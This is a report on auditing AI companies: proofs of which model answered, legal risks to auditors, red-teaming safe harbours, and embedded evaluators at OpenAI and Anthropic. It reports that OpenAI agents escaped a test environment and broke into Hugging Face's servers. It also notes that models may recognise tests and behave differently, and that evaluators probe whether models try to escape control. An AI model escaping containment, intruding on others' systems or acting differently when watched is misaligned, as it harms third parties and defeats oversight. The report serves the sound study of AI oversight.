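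A dishonest company could also load doctored records onto the server. Secure enclaves, which are chips with a secret key built in at the factory, address part of this problem. They can produce a fingerprint of the software they are running, which an auditor can check against the program everyone agreed to. Several organisations can each keep a veto over the use of their own data. If the fingerprint also covers the model file, it can show which model produced an answer. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and still has to find out whether the company loaded genuine data.

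### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It lets a company prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company can use one to prove that an answer came from the model it registered, while keeping the model's weights secret.

Sun, Li and Zhang built one such system in *zkLLM* (2024), for language models. In outline, it works like this:

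1. Before the audit, the company publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. Nobody can recover the weights from it, and the company can't later find different weights that match it.
2. The auditor sends a question, and the company runs the model and returns the answer.
3. The company generates a proof that the committed weights turn that question into that answer.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, which takes far less computing than running the proof's calculations again.

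Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, and a simple trick makes that quick to check. Suppose the company says that multiplying its activations $X$ by its weights $W$ gives $Y$. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the auditor picks a random list of numbers $r$ and tests whether

$$X(Wr) = Yr$$

If $Y$ is wrong anywhere, the two sides match with probability at most $1/q$, where $q$ is the number of values each entry of $r$ can take. Proof systems use values of $q$ with dozens of digits, so a false answer almost certainly fails the test. The auditor can't calculate $Wr$ without the weights, so zkLLM uses a more elaborate version of this test, called the sum-check protocol. The company answers random challenges, and the commitment stops it from changing the weights to suit them. Other methods cover the steps that aren't multiplication.

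zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving every answer in the earlier 400-query bias audit would take about 100 hours, and much less for a typical hiring classifier, which is far smaller. The 3,000 tests in the safety example would take about a month on one processor, though a company could run many proofs at once. Leading models are much larger, so proofs for them would require more computation, but proof systems have been improving since 2024.

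This would solve the problem of falsified answers. It would also help detect a company that switches models after the audit, if the auditor could demand proofs for a random sample of answers to real customers. But a proof doesn't show that the questions were good or that the registered model is safe. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture to check the proof, which METR lists among the most sensitive information.

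None of these methods replaces reading documents and interviewing staff. In comments to the NTIA, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, suggested that a company that really can't show something securely should say publicly which dangerous abilities it tests for, how it tests for them and what it would do if it found them. Outsiders would still have to take the results on trust, but they could criticise the tests.

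### The OpenAI dismissals

An audit agreement can specify exactly what a company will share but still leave its employees unsure what they may tell the auditor. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows why this matters. That July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate.

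About a month after METR reported, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an unnamed outside AI safety organisation.

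OpenAI has said little about what the fired researchers did. It said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

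That link comes from Korbak, who said OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In an open letter on 8 October, the three said that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still working out its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they stood (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

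The other two cases seem different. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning possible to monitor. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported the mistake within minutes.

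Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own version. An employer is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a well-meaning auditor, but the two sides disagree specifically about whether the rules were clear at the time. Korbak and colleagues say they weren't, and they worry that OpenAI could use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

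Unclear rules are a problem for an audit whichever account is true. An employee who might lose their job for revealing too much will probably withhold information the auditor needs, and the auditor may never find out. Unclear rules can also expose the auditor to legal risk. Under the US definition, a person can misappropriate a trade secret by using or disclosing it when they had reason to know it came from someone breaking a duty of secrecy.

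The letter asks OpenAI to set out how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. A company could do this before an audit starts by giving its staff and the auditor the same written list of what they can discuss, and by naming someone who can quickly decide about anything not on it.

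## The legal risks of being audited and of auditing

A company may refuse an audit even if its secrets are safe, because someone could later use the findings against it in court. Auditors take legal risks too. People who relied on a hired auditor's favourable report might sue the auditor if the report was wrong, and a researcher who tests a product uninvited could be sued or banned.

### Losing plausible deniability

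*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, quotes Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, on why companies most often decide not to hire her. Their lawyers tell her that if she finds a problem the company can't fix, it will lose plausible deniability, and "we don't want to be the next cigarette company".

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. An audit showing that a hiring tool rejected too many older applicants could be strong evidence against the company, and its date would show how long the company had known.

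Some laws make companies liable only for what they know about. OpenX, an online advertising company, paid civil penalties in 2021 under a children's privacy law that required "actual knowledge". According to Farley and Lansang, it had that knowledge only because its staff had reviewed its software's decisions.

### Putting the lawyers in charge of testing

US companies can reduce this risk by having lawyers direct their internal audits. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, but it doesn't normally protect the underlying facts. It isn't obvious whether a bias test counts as a protected communication or an underlying fact.

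*Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over hiring software, has produced the most detailed federal ruling on the question so far. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, the software's supplier, instead of the employers. He and the applicants who joined him wanted to see Workday's bias tests, among other records. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's May 2026 ruling.

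| What the applicants wanted | Did Workday have to produce it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data from Workday's bias tests | No | Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice |
| Records of people who applied to Workday's customers | No | Workday had no legal right to demand the records from its customers |
| Workday's federal filings about its own workforce | Yes | Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring |

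The applicants argued that code and test data are facts, no matter who supervises the test. Beeler accepted that facts aren't privileged, but held that the lawyers' choice of data could reveal their thinking. The ruling also protected the testing code and the results, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers. It helped Workday that the results had never gone to a regulator and that only people who needed them for legal advice could see them.

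The applicants argued that Workday couldn't withhold its bias tests after publishing a fact sheet that told customers about them. Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned the tests only outside the lawsuit. District Judge Rita Lin let the ruling stand in June. The same week, Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). A company can therefore advertise that it tests while keeping the results secret, at least until it relies on them in court.

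Privilege may encourage companies to test, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results. A company risks losing the protection if it publishes its results or shares them with a regulator or an external auditor. The applicants argued that Workday had given up its privilege, in part by sharing data on one of its tools with an external auditor.

Secrecy can also hinder repairs. Favro's *AI Governance* advises companies to consider restricting such data to lawyers and technical experts working under them, so the engineers who could fix a fault might never read about it.

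The law firm Houston Harbaugh recommends keeping tests done to get legal advice separate from tests done for regulatory compliance. A company that did so could learn of a fault from the private tests and publish only the compliance tests. Worries about legal risk may also explain why some New York employers never posted audits they had paid for.

### Where the Workday case stands

The case could make other vendors answer for decisions made with their software. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to continue, even for people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly run the screening from its California headquarters. Under that law, a company that acts as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to the law firm Duane Morris' podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Lin also allowed a claim that the software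 can detect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history.

The largest group so far is applicants aged 40 or over. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed them to sue together, and more than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court hasn't yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

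Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The first point could be a serious problem for the group. The second is weaker, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly have been rejected everywhere. An auditor would need to compare selection rates with and without the feature, among all applicants including the successful ones, to find out whether it changed anyone's chances.

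The plaintiffs have had trouble getting that data. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data from discovery doesn't include it. Beeler had ruled that Workday didn't control its customers' records, but some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Workday did have to hand over federal filings that count its own employees by race and sex, but these don't show whom its customers rejected.

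Private lawsuits like this one have also become more important because the federal government has withdrawn from enforcing civil rights law on the theory of disparate impact. Under that theory, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, whatever its purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop such enforcement in April 2025. The commission had earlier supported Mobley.

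### Is it safer not to test?

A plaintiff claiming disparate impact doesn't have to show that the company intended or knew about the disparity, so ignorance is a poor defence. Knowledge can still increase the penalty. Under federal age discrimination law, for example, a wilful violation can double an award of lost pay. But "wilful" covers reckless disregard of the law as well as knowledge, so a company that refused to test because it feared the result might be no better off.

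Testing can also help a company defend itself. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make bias testing or its absence relevant evidence, along with the quality of the testing, its results and the company's response. But a company would probably have to reveal its tests to get credit for them, and Houston Harbaugh warns that using favourable results in court risks the privilege over the underlying data. The lawyers on Duane Morris' podcast, who also advise employers, say employers need to know whether their tools' outcomes are regularly audited for disparate impact.

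Refusing to test is therefore a bad legal strategy for a company that would repair or drop a faulty tool. Refusing makes more sense for a company that would keep using the tool anyway, because a report it had ignored would be among the most damaging documents in court. Unfortunately, applicants to that kind of company are the ones who most need an audit.

Farley and Lansang propose a safe harbour for companies that fail an audit, to encourage them to be open with auditors. A company would get a period to fix the system, and its liability for claims arising from the system's operation would be suspended during that time. This would remove much of the incentive to hide a fault, but someone whom the system wrongly rejected during that period might have no remedy. A narrower rule could keep the audit report out of court but let applicants sue on other evidence, which would leave them no worse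 off than if the audit had never happened.

### When the auditor gets it wrong

Suppose an auditor clears a hiring tool that later turns out to discriminate. The company that commissioned the audit can sue the auditor for breach of contract or negligence, unless the contract rules this out. Anyone else would find it much harder to sue the auditor.

US courts have dealt with the same problem in accounting. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case from 1931, a lender relied on a careless audit of a company that turned out to be insolvent. The court let the lender sue for fraud but not for negligence, because negligence claims could expose an accountant to unlimited liability to strangers for one mistake. Many states have since made it somewhat easier for people to sue if the auditor knew they would rely on the report.

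Under that approach, an employer might be able to sue the auditor if the auditor knew that a vendor would show the employer the report. A rejected applicant's claim would probably fail because the applicant never saw the report or relied on it. The people most affected by a bad bias audit may therefore have the weakest claim against the auditor, although they can still sue the employer.

Farley and Lansang note that securities law can make financial auditors liable for some of their clients' practices, and they expect AI auditors' responsibilities to develop as new laws are passed. Like Brundage and colleagues, they want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee AI auditors. The PCAOB gives financial auditors 12 months to fix problems with their quality control before it publishes its criticisms. Insufficient evidence is a common deficiency in financial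 audits, and Farley and Lansang expect AI audits to have the same problem, partly because companies limit access.

Professional standards would make it easier for an injured client to prove that an auditor was careless, and for a careful auditor to rebut that claim. Both are hard now because there is so little agreement on what a competent AI audit includes. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular specialties. An evaluator could be accredited to test a model's hacking skills, for example, without being presented as an expert in biology.

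Holding auditors liable would require insurance as well as accreditation, because accreditation doesn't cover damages. A small non-profit that charges $300,000 for an audit can't cover the losses from a major failure of the system it examined. Without insurance, it might turn down the riskiest companies or write a report so hedged that nobody could rely on it. An insurer could encourage care by charging careless auditors more, but it would need enough past claims to set its prices.

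Brundage and colleagues focus on insurance for developers. They want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the public sector to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. This would help auditors indirectly, because injured people would have less reason to sue the auditor if the developer could pay.

Some proposals protect auditors instead of making them liable. Raji and colleagues list legal immunity and protection from retaliation among the privileges an audit system can grant. Narrow immunity is compatible with liability, since a law could stop a company from suing over an honest but unwelcome finding and still let people who relied on a careless report seek compensation.

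### Testing without permission

Independent auditors usually have to accept a website's terms of service rather than negotiate a contract. These terms often forbid fake accounts and scraping (automated data collection), both standard methods for finding discrimination online.

The most serious legal threat to auditors has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law from the 1980s against accessing computers "without authorization". If breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access, a researcher who sent fake applications to a job site that bans them could be committing a crime.

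Christian Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act before anyone had used it against them. Some of them planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers to test hiring sites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that this would not be a crime under the Act merely because it broke the sites' terms. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer did not violate it by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though his purpose was improper.

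Farley and Lansang caution that neither case settled when a written policy could create a violation. In an earlier case between Facebook and Power Ventures, an appeals court held that breaking the site's terms didn't by itself violate the Act, but that continuing to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter did. A company may therefore still be able to turn a breach of its terms into a legal threat by sending a letter. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the Act, but it's unclear whether a bias test counts as security research, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

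### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

A company often doesn't need to go to court to stop an outside audit. Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory were studying whether Facebook's advertising system amplified political misinformation, using data from volunteers who had installed a browser extension. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying their scraping broke its terms of service.

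Facebook also invoked its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. Samuel Levine, then the agency's acting head of consumer protection and now the New York City commissioner who enforces the hiring law, publicly rejected that explanation. The privacy question was real, because a tool that collects ads can also pick up information about people who never agreed to take part, though the researchers said they didn't collect it. But Facebook was deciding that question in a dispute about research into its own conduct.

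The rulings on computer misuse don't prevent such bans, which can stop an audit as effectively as a lawsuit. The artist Reid Southen lost his account with Midjourney, an image generator, after showing that it could produce near-copies of film stills. Bans are a particular problem for people who test AI models for safety, because an auditor checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, and an automated filter may not be able to tell the auditor from someone who wants to make one.

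### A promise not to punish testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to make two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects those researchers from losing their accounts. The paper suggests that companies let independent reviewers, such as universities, vet researchers, and give anyone they ban a proper way to appeal.

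OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had legal safe harbours at the time, but these mainly covered conventional security research, such as finding ways to break into a company's systems. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes their safe harbours much less useful to researchers whose findings could embarrass them. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the measures that developers and policymakers needed to introduce.

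In 2025, Longpre and colleagues broadened the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, so telling only the first company can leave the others exposed.

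A criminal could claim to be a researcher to get the legal protection meant for auditors. Vetting people in advance makes this harder, but it can exclude outsiders without a university post, and a company that does its own vetting can keep out its critics. If the company judges good faith afterwards, anyone can start testing, but nobody knows beforehand whether they will be protected. It seems a reasonable compromise to require independent vetting for risky tests and let people run ordinary ones under clear rules without applying. Testing a hiring site with invented applicants, for example, needs much less supervision than trying to get an AI system to give instructions for a biological weapon.

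Safe harbours could also leave people who are harmed by testing without a remedy. To avoid this "liability gap", Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice. The danger is smaller when the safe harbour is just a company's promise, because the promise binds nobody else. Users could still sue a researcher who published their private conversations. A law that blocked everyone's claims would be riskier, and researchers don't need one to be safe from retaliation by the company they are testing.

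## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Researchers who test an AI product without permission see about as much as any customer. AI companies have now given a few outsiders far more access, including desks, laptops and permission to read internal records and question staff. These embedded evaluators are hard to classify as internal or external auditors. They see much of what an internal auditor sees, but they work for another organisation and can publish their conclusions. The company still decides whether to let them in, what they can look at and whether to have them back.

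*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026. In it, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. By December, Anthropic had given six METR staff employee-like access and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations.

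### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators used to test mainly a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, gives three reasons:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.
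- The danger depends on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model. A test of the model won't show whether the company monitors all its agents, or what staff do when an alarm goes off.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. It began during OpenAI's internal testing, so no check on a finished product could have caught it.

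A model can also pick up a bad behavior during training and later stop showing it. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, which mentioned that it might be in a test 2% of the time at the start of one stage of training and over 20% by the end. If a later version never mentions tests, an evaluator who sees only that version can't tell whether it no longer considers the possibility or just no longer writes it down. An evaluator with the intermediate versions and a sample of the training tasks would have a better chance of finding out. Some models are also meant only for internal use, so a test tied to public release would never cover them.

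Working on site can also help protect secrets. A remote evaluator may need login credentials sent over the internet, whereas one inside the building can use a company laptop and leave it there. But an evaluator on site may also overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or hear from an employee about a worry that hasn't reached management. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a risk for the company and suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, but the chance to learn such things is also one of the better reasons for having evaluators on site.

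Much of the argument for embedding evaluators is an argument for deeper access, which doesn't always require working on site. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, and a company can share intermediate versions of a model through the same kind of interface that customers use. Working on site probably matters most for examining material that is too sensitive to send out, and for noticing when a written procedure doesn't match what people do.

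### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the policy research institute GovAI, set out seven questions that a company and an evaluator have to settle.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; limits on what agents can do; whether models behave as intended | All three, at least |
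| How do they gather evidence? | Using internal systems, questioning staff, reading documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come, if not continuously? | When the company likes, on a schedule, after particular events, or unannounced | On a schedule, and after serious incidents or major changes |
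| What does the contract cover? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A senior employee, then the board; in time, the government for the worst cases |

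A company that decides when each review takes place can choose a time when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents that but gives staff time to tidy up the documents. Unannounced visits are hard to arrange if evaluators first need vetting and company laptops. Reviews that follow an incident depend on the company reporting it.

A continuous presence avoids most of these problems, but the evaluators may grow close to the people they assess. Charnock et al. suggest having non-embedded colleagues check the evaluators' findings, or rotating the evaluators. Gujarat's pollution auditors also had to rotate, yet most of their reports were unreliable, so rotation alone is unlikely to be enough.

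Charnock and colleagues include the option of a contract that eases a company's legal worries by letting it withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings. This looks like a mistake, because the public would then see only the assessments that companies found acceptable. It also goes against their own recommendations that evaluators keep editorial control and that companies have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information.

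### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how its agents had behaved. The two organisations agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI didn't pay for the work but supplied about $400,000 in computing credits. It had the right to redact the report, which came out in August 2026.

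The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI agreed to further visits, for a total of six days, so that the investigators could clear up questions and fix problems in earlier drafts. They asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts. But even on site, they couldn't query the model involved or get infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

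METR admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected its drafting. This is unusually direct evidence that evaluators feel pressure to protect their access even when nobody is paying them, which Brundage and colleagues could only suspect. The admission doesn't show that METR changed a conclusion, and METR deserves credit for making it. Other evaluators may feel the same pressure and not disclose it.

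The credits are harder to judge. Their amount falls within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest assurance level, but an evaluator can't bank credits or pay salaries with them. However, METR uses the access and tokens that AI companies provide for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An organisation that came to rely on them would have something to lose if it fell out with a company.

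### The September pledges and the autumn agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether each company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed more general support.

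Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication.

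OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The most detailed public terms are in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
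| Length | Ongoing | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risk assessments and safety practices | Whether models try to escape OpenAI's control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training versions, data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
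| Limits on publication | Required redactions, but no veto | Redaction of confidential information; restrictions on using what staff say | Redaction of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

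The ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes one of the main benefits of working inside the company. Transluce will test at least one such model, but the public will get results only for models that OpenAI has already released. OpenAI has a fair point that describing an unreleased model could help its competitors. But the agreement also prohibits a simple statement of whether the company's tests worked on that model, which would reveal much less.

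OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such approval isn't unusual, as countries must also consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites. But the public has more reason to worry about evaluators' ties to the company than about their ties to its competitors, which will probably be the company's main concern.

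Evaluators may also face limits on publishing what employees tell them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but if an employee describes a problem that left no written record, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

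The other two agreements are quite different. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within the access it has. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some findings, but it has no obvious standard for judging OpenAI, so "audit" is probably the wrong word.

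Transluce takes disagreements first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly, and will give it the complete, unredacted report. This is one of the best terms in any of the agreements because it lets people who don't run the product teams see the redacted evidence, but it works only if the committee is willing to act on that evidence.

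Payment varies less than access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace. Anthropic also has an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for that work, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Philanthropy could hardly match that, so this spending may be the quickest way to train more evaluators, but it would also tie a large part of the new profession to one of the companies it assesses.

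### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The largest embedded assessment so far began before any of these announcements. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, or about half a year's work for one person, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

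The METR team saw internal test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this mainly on how fast an index combining scores from many benchmarks had risen before and after October 2025.

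| How METR measured it | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be low because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the rate of progress has doubled and the effects of the causes add up, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

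Small differences matter here because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently" do so. METR's interval runs from well below two to well above it, so its assessment alone can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

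Inside access let METR see doubts that no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report, which METR also read, was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two and a comment that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but it left out most of the doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low.

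Readers can't check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be very valuable to its rivals. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

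METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another team might have reached a different number. Nobody can repeat METR's analysis without Anthropic's permission. A second evaluator with the same access would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks.

A smaller concern is that METR probably spent the free tokens on Anthropic's models, in which case the company's AI helped to analyse the evidence about the company. Ghanem and Al-Bander would rate this arrangement low on independence. The lack of independence probably matters less here than in a test of the model's honesty, because people can check a calculation about benchmark scores.

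### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei pointed to banking as a precedent, since some regulators keep supervisors inside the banks they oversee. Charnock and colleagues describe several similar systems in the US. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, has a continuous presence at banks with assets above $500 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and meat companies can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

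The daily work may be similar, but these inspectors have legal authority. A national bank can't make its examiners leave. They can question its officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR can't make Anthropic produce a document or pause a training run, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners mostly cannot do because their reports on individual banks are confidential. An examiner who finds a serious problem can rely on the regulator to act, but an embedded evaluator has to persuade the company or alert people outside it. Redaction therefore weakens METR more than it would a regulator, because most of METR's power comes from publicity.

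*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

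The point about authority is right, and a contract probably can't fix it. Staffing is also a weakness, because two and a half people can cover only a small part of a company that size. The social ties are worrying, but METR has published conclusions Anthropic might not have wanted, including its criticism of the staff survey in an earlier risk report. The November assessment is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Amodei had already named AI's role in speeding up AI research as a leading concern, so the finding supported his public argument.

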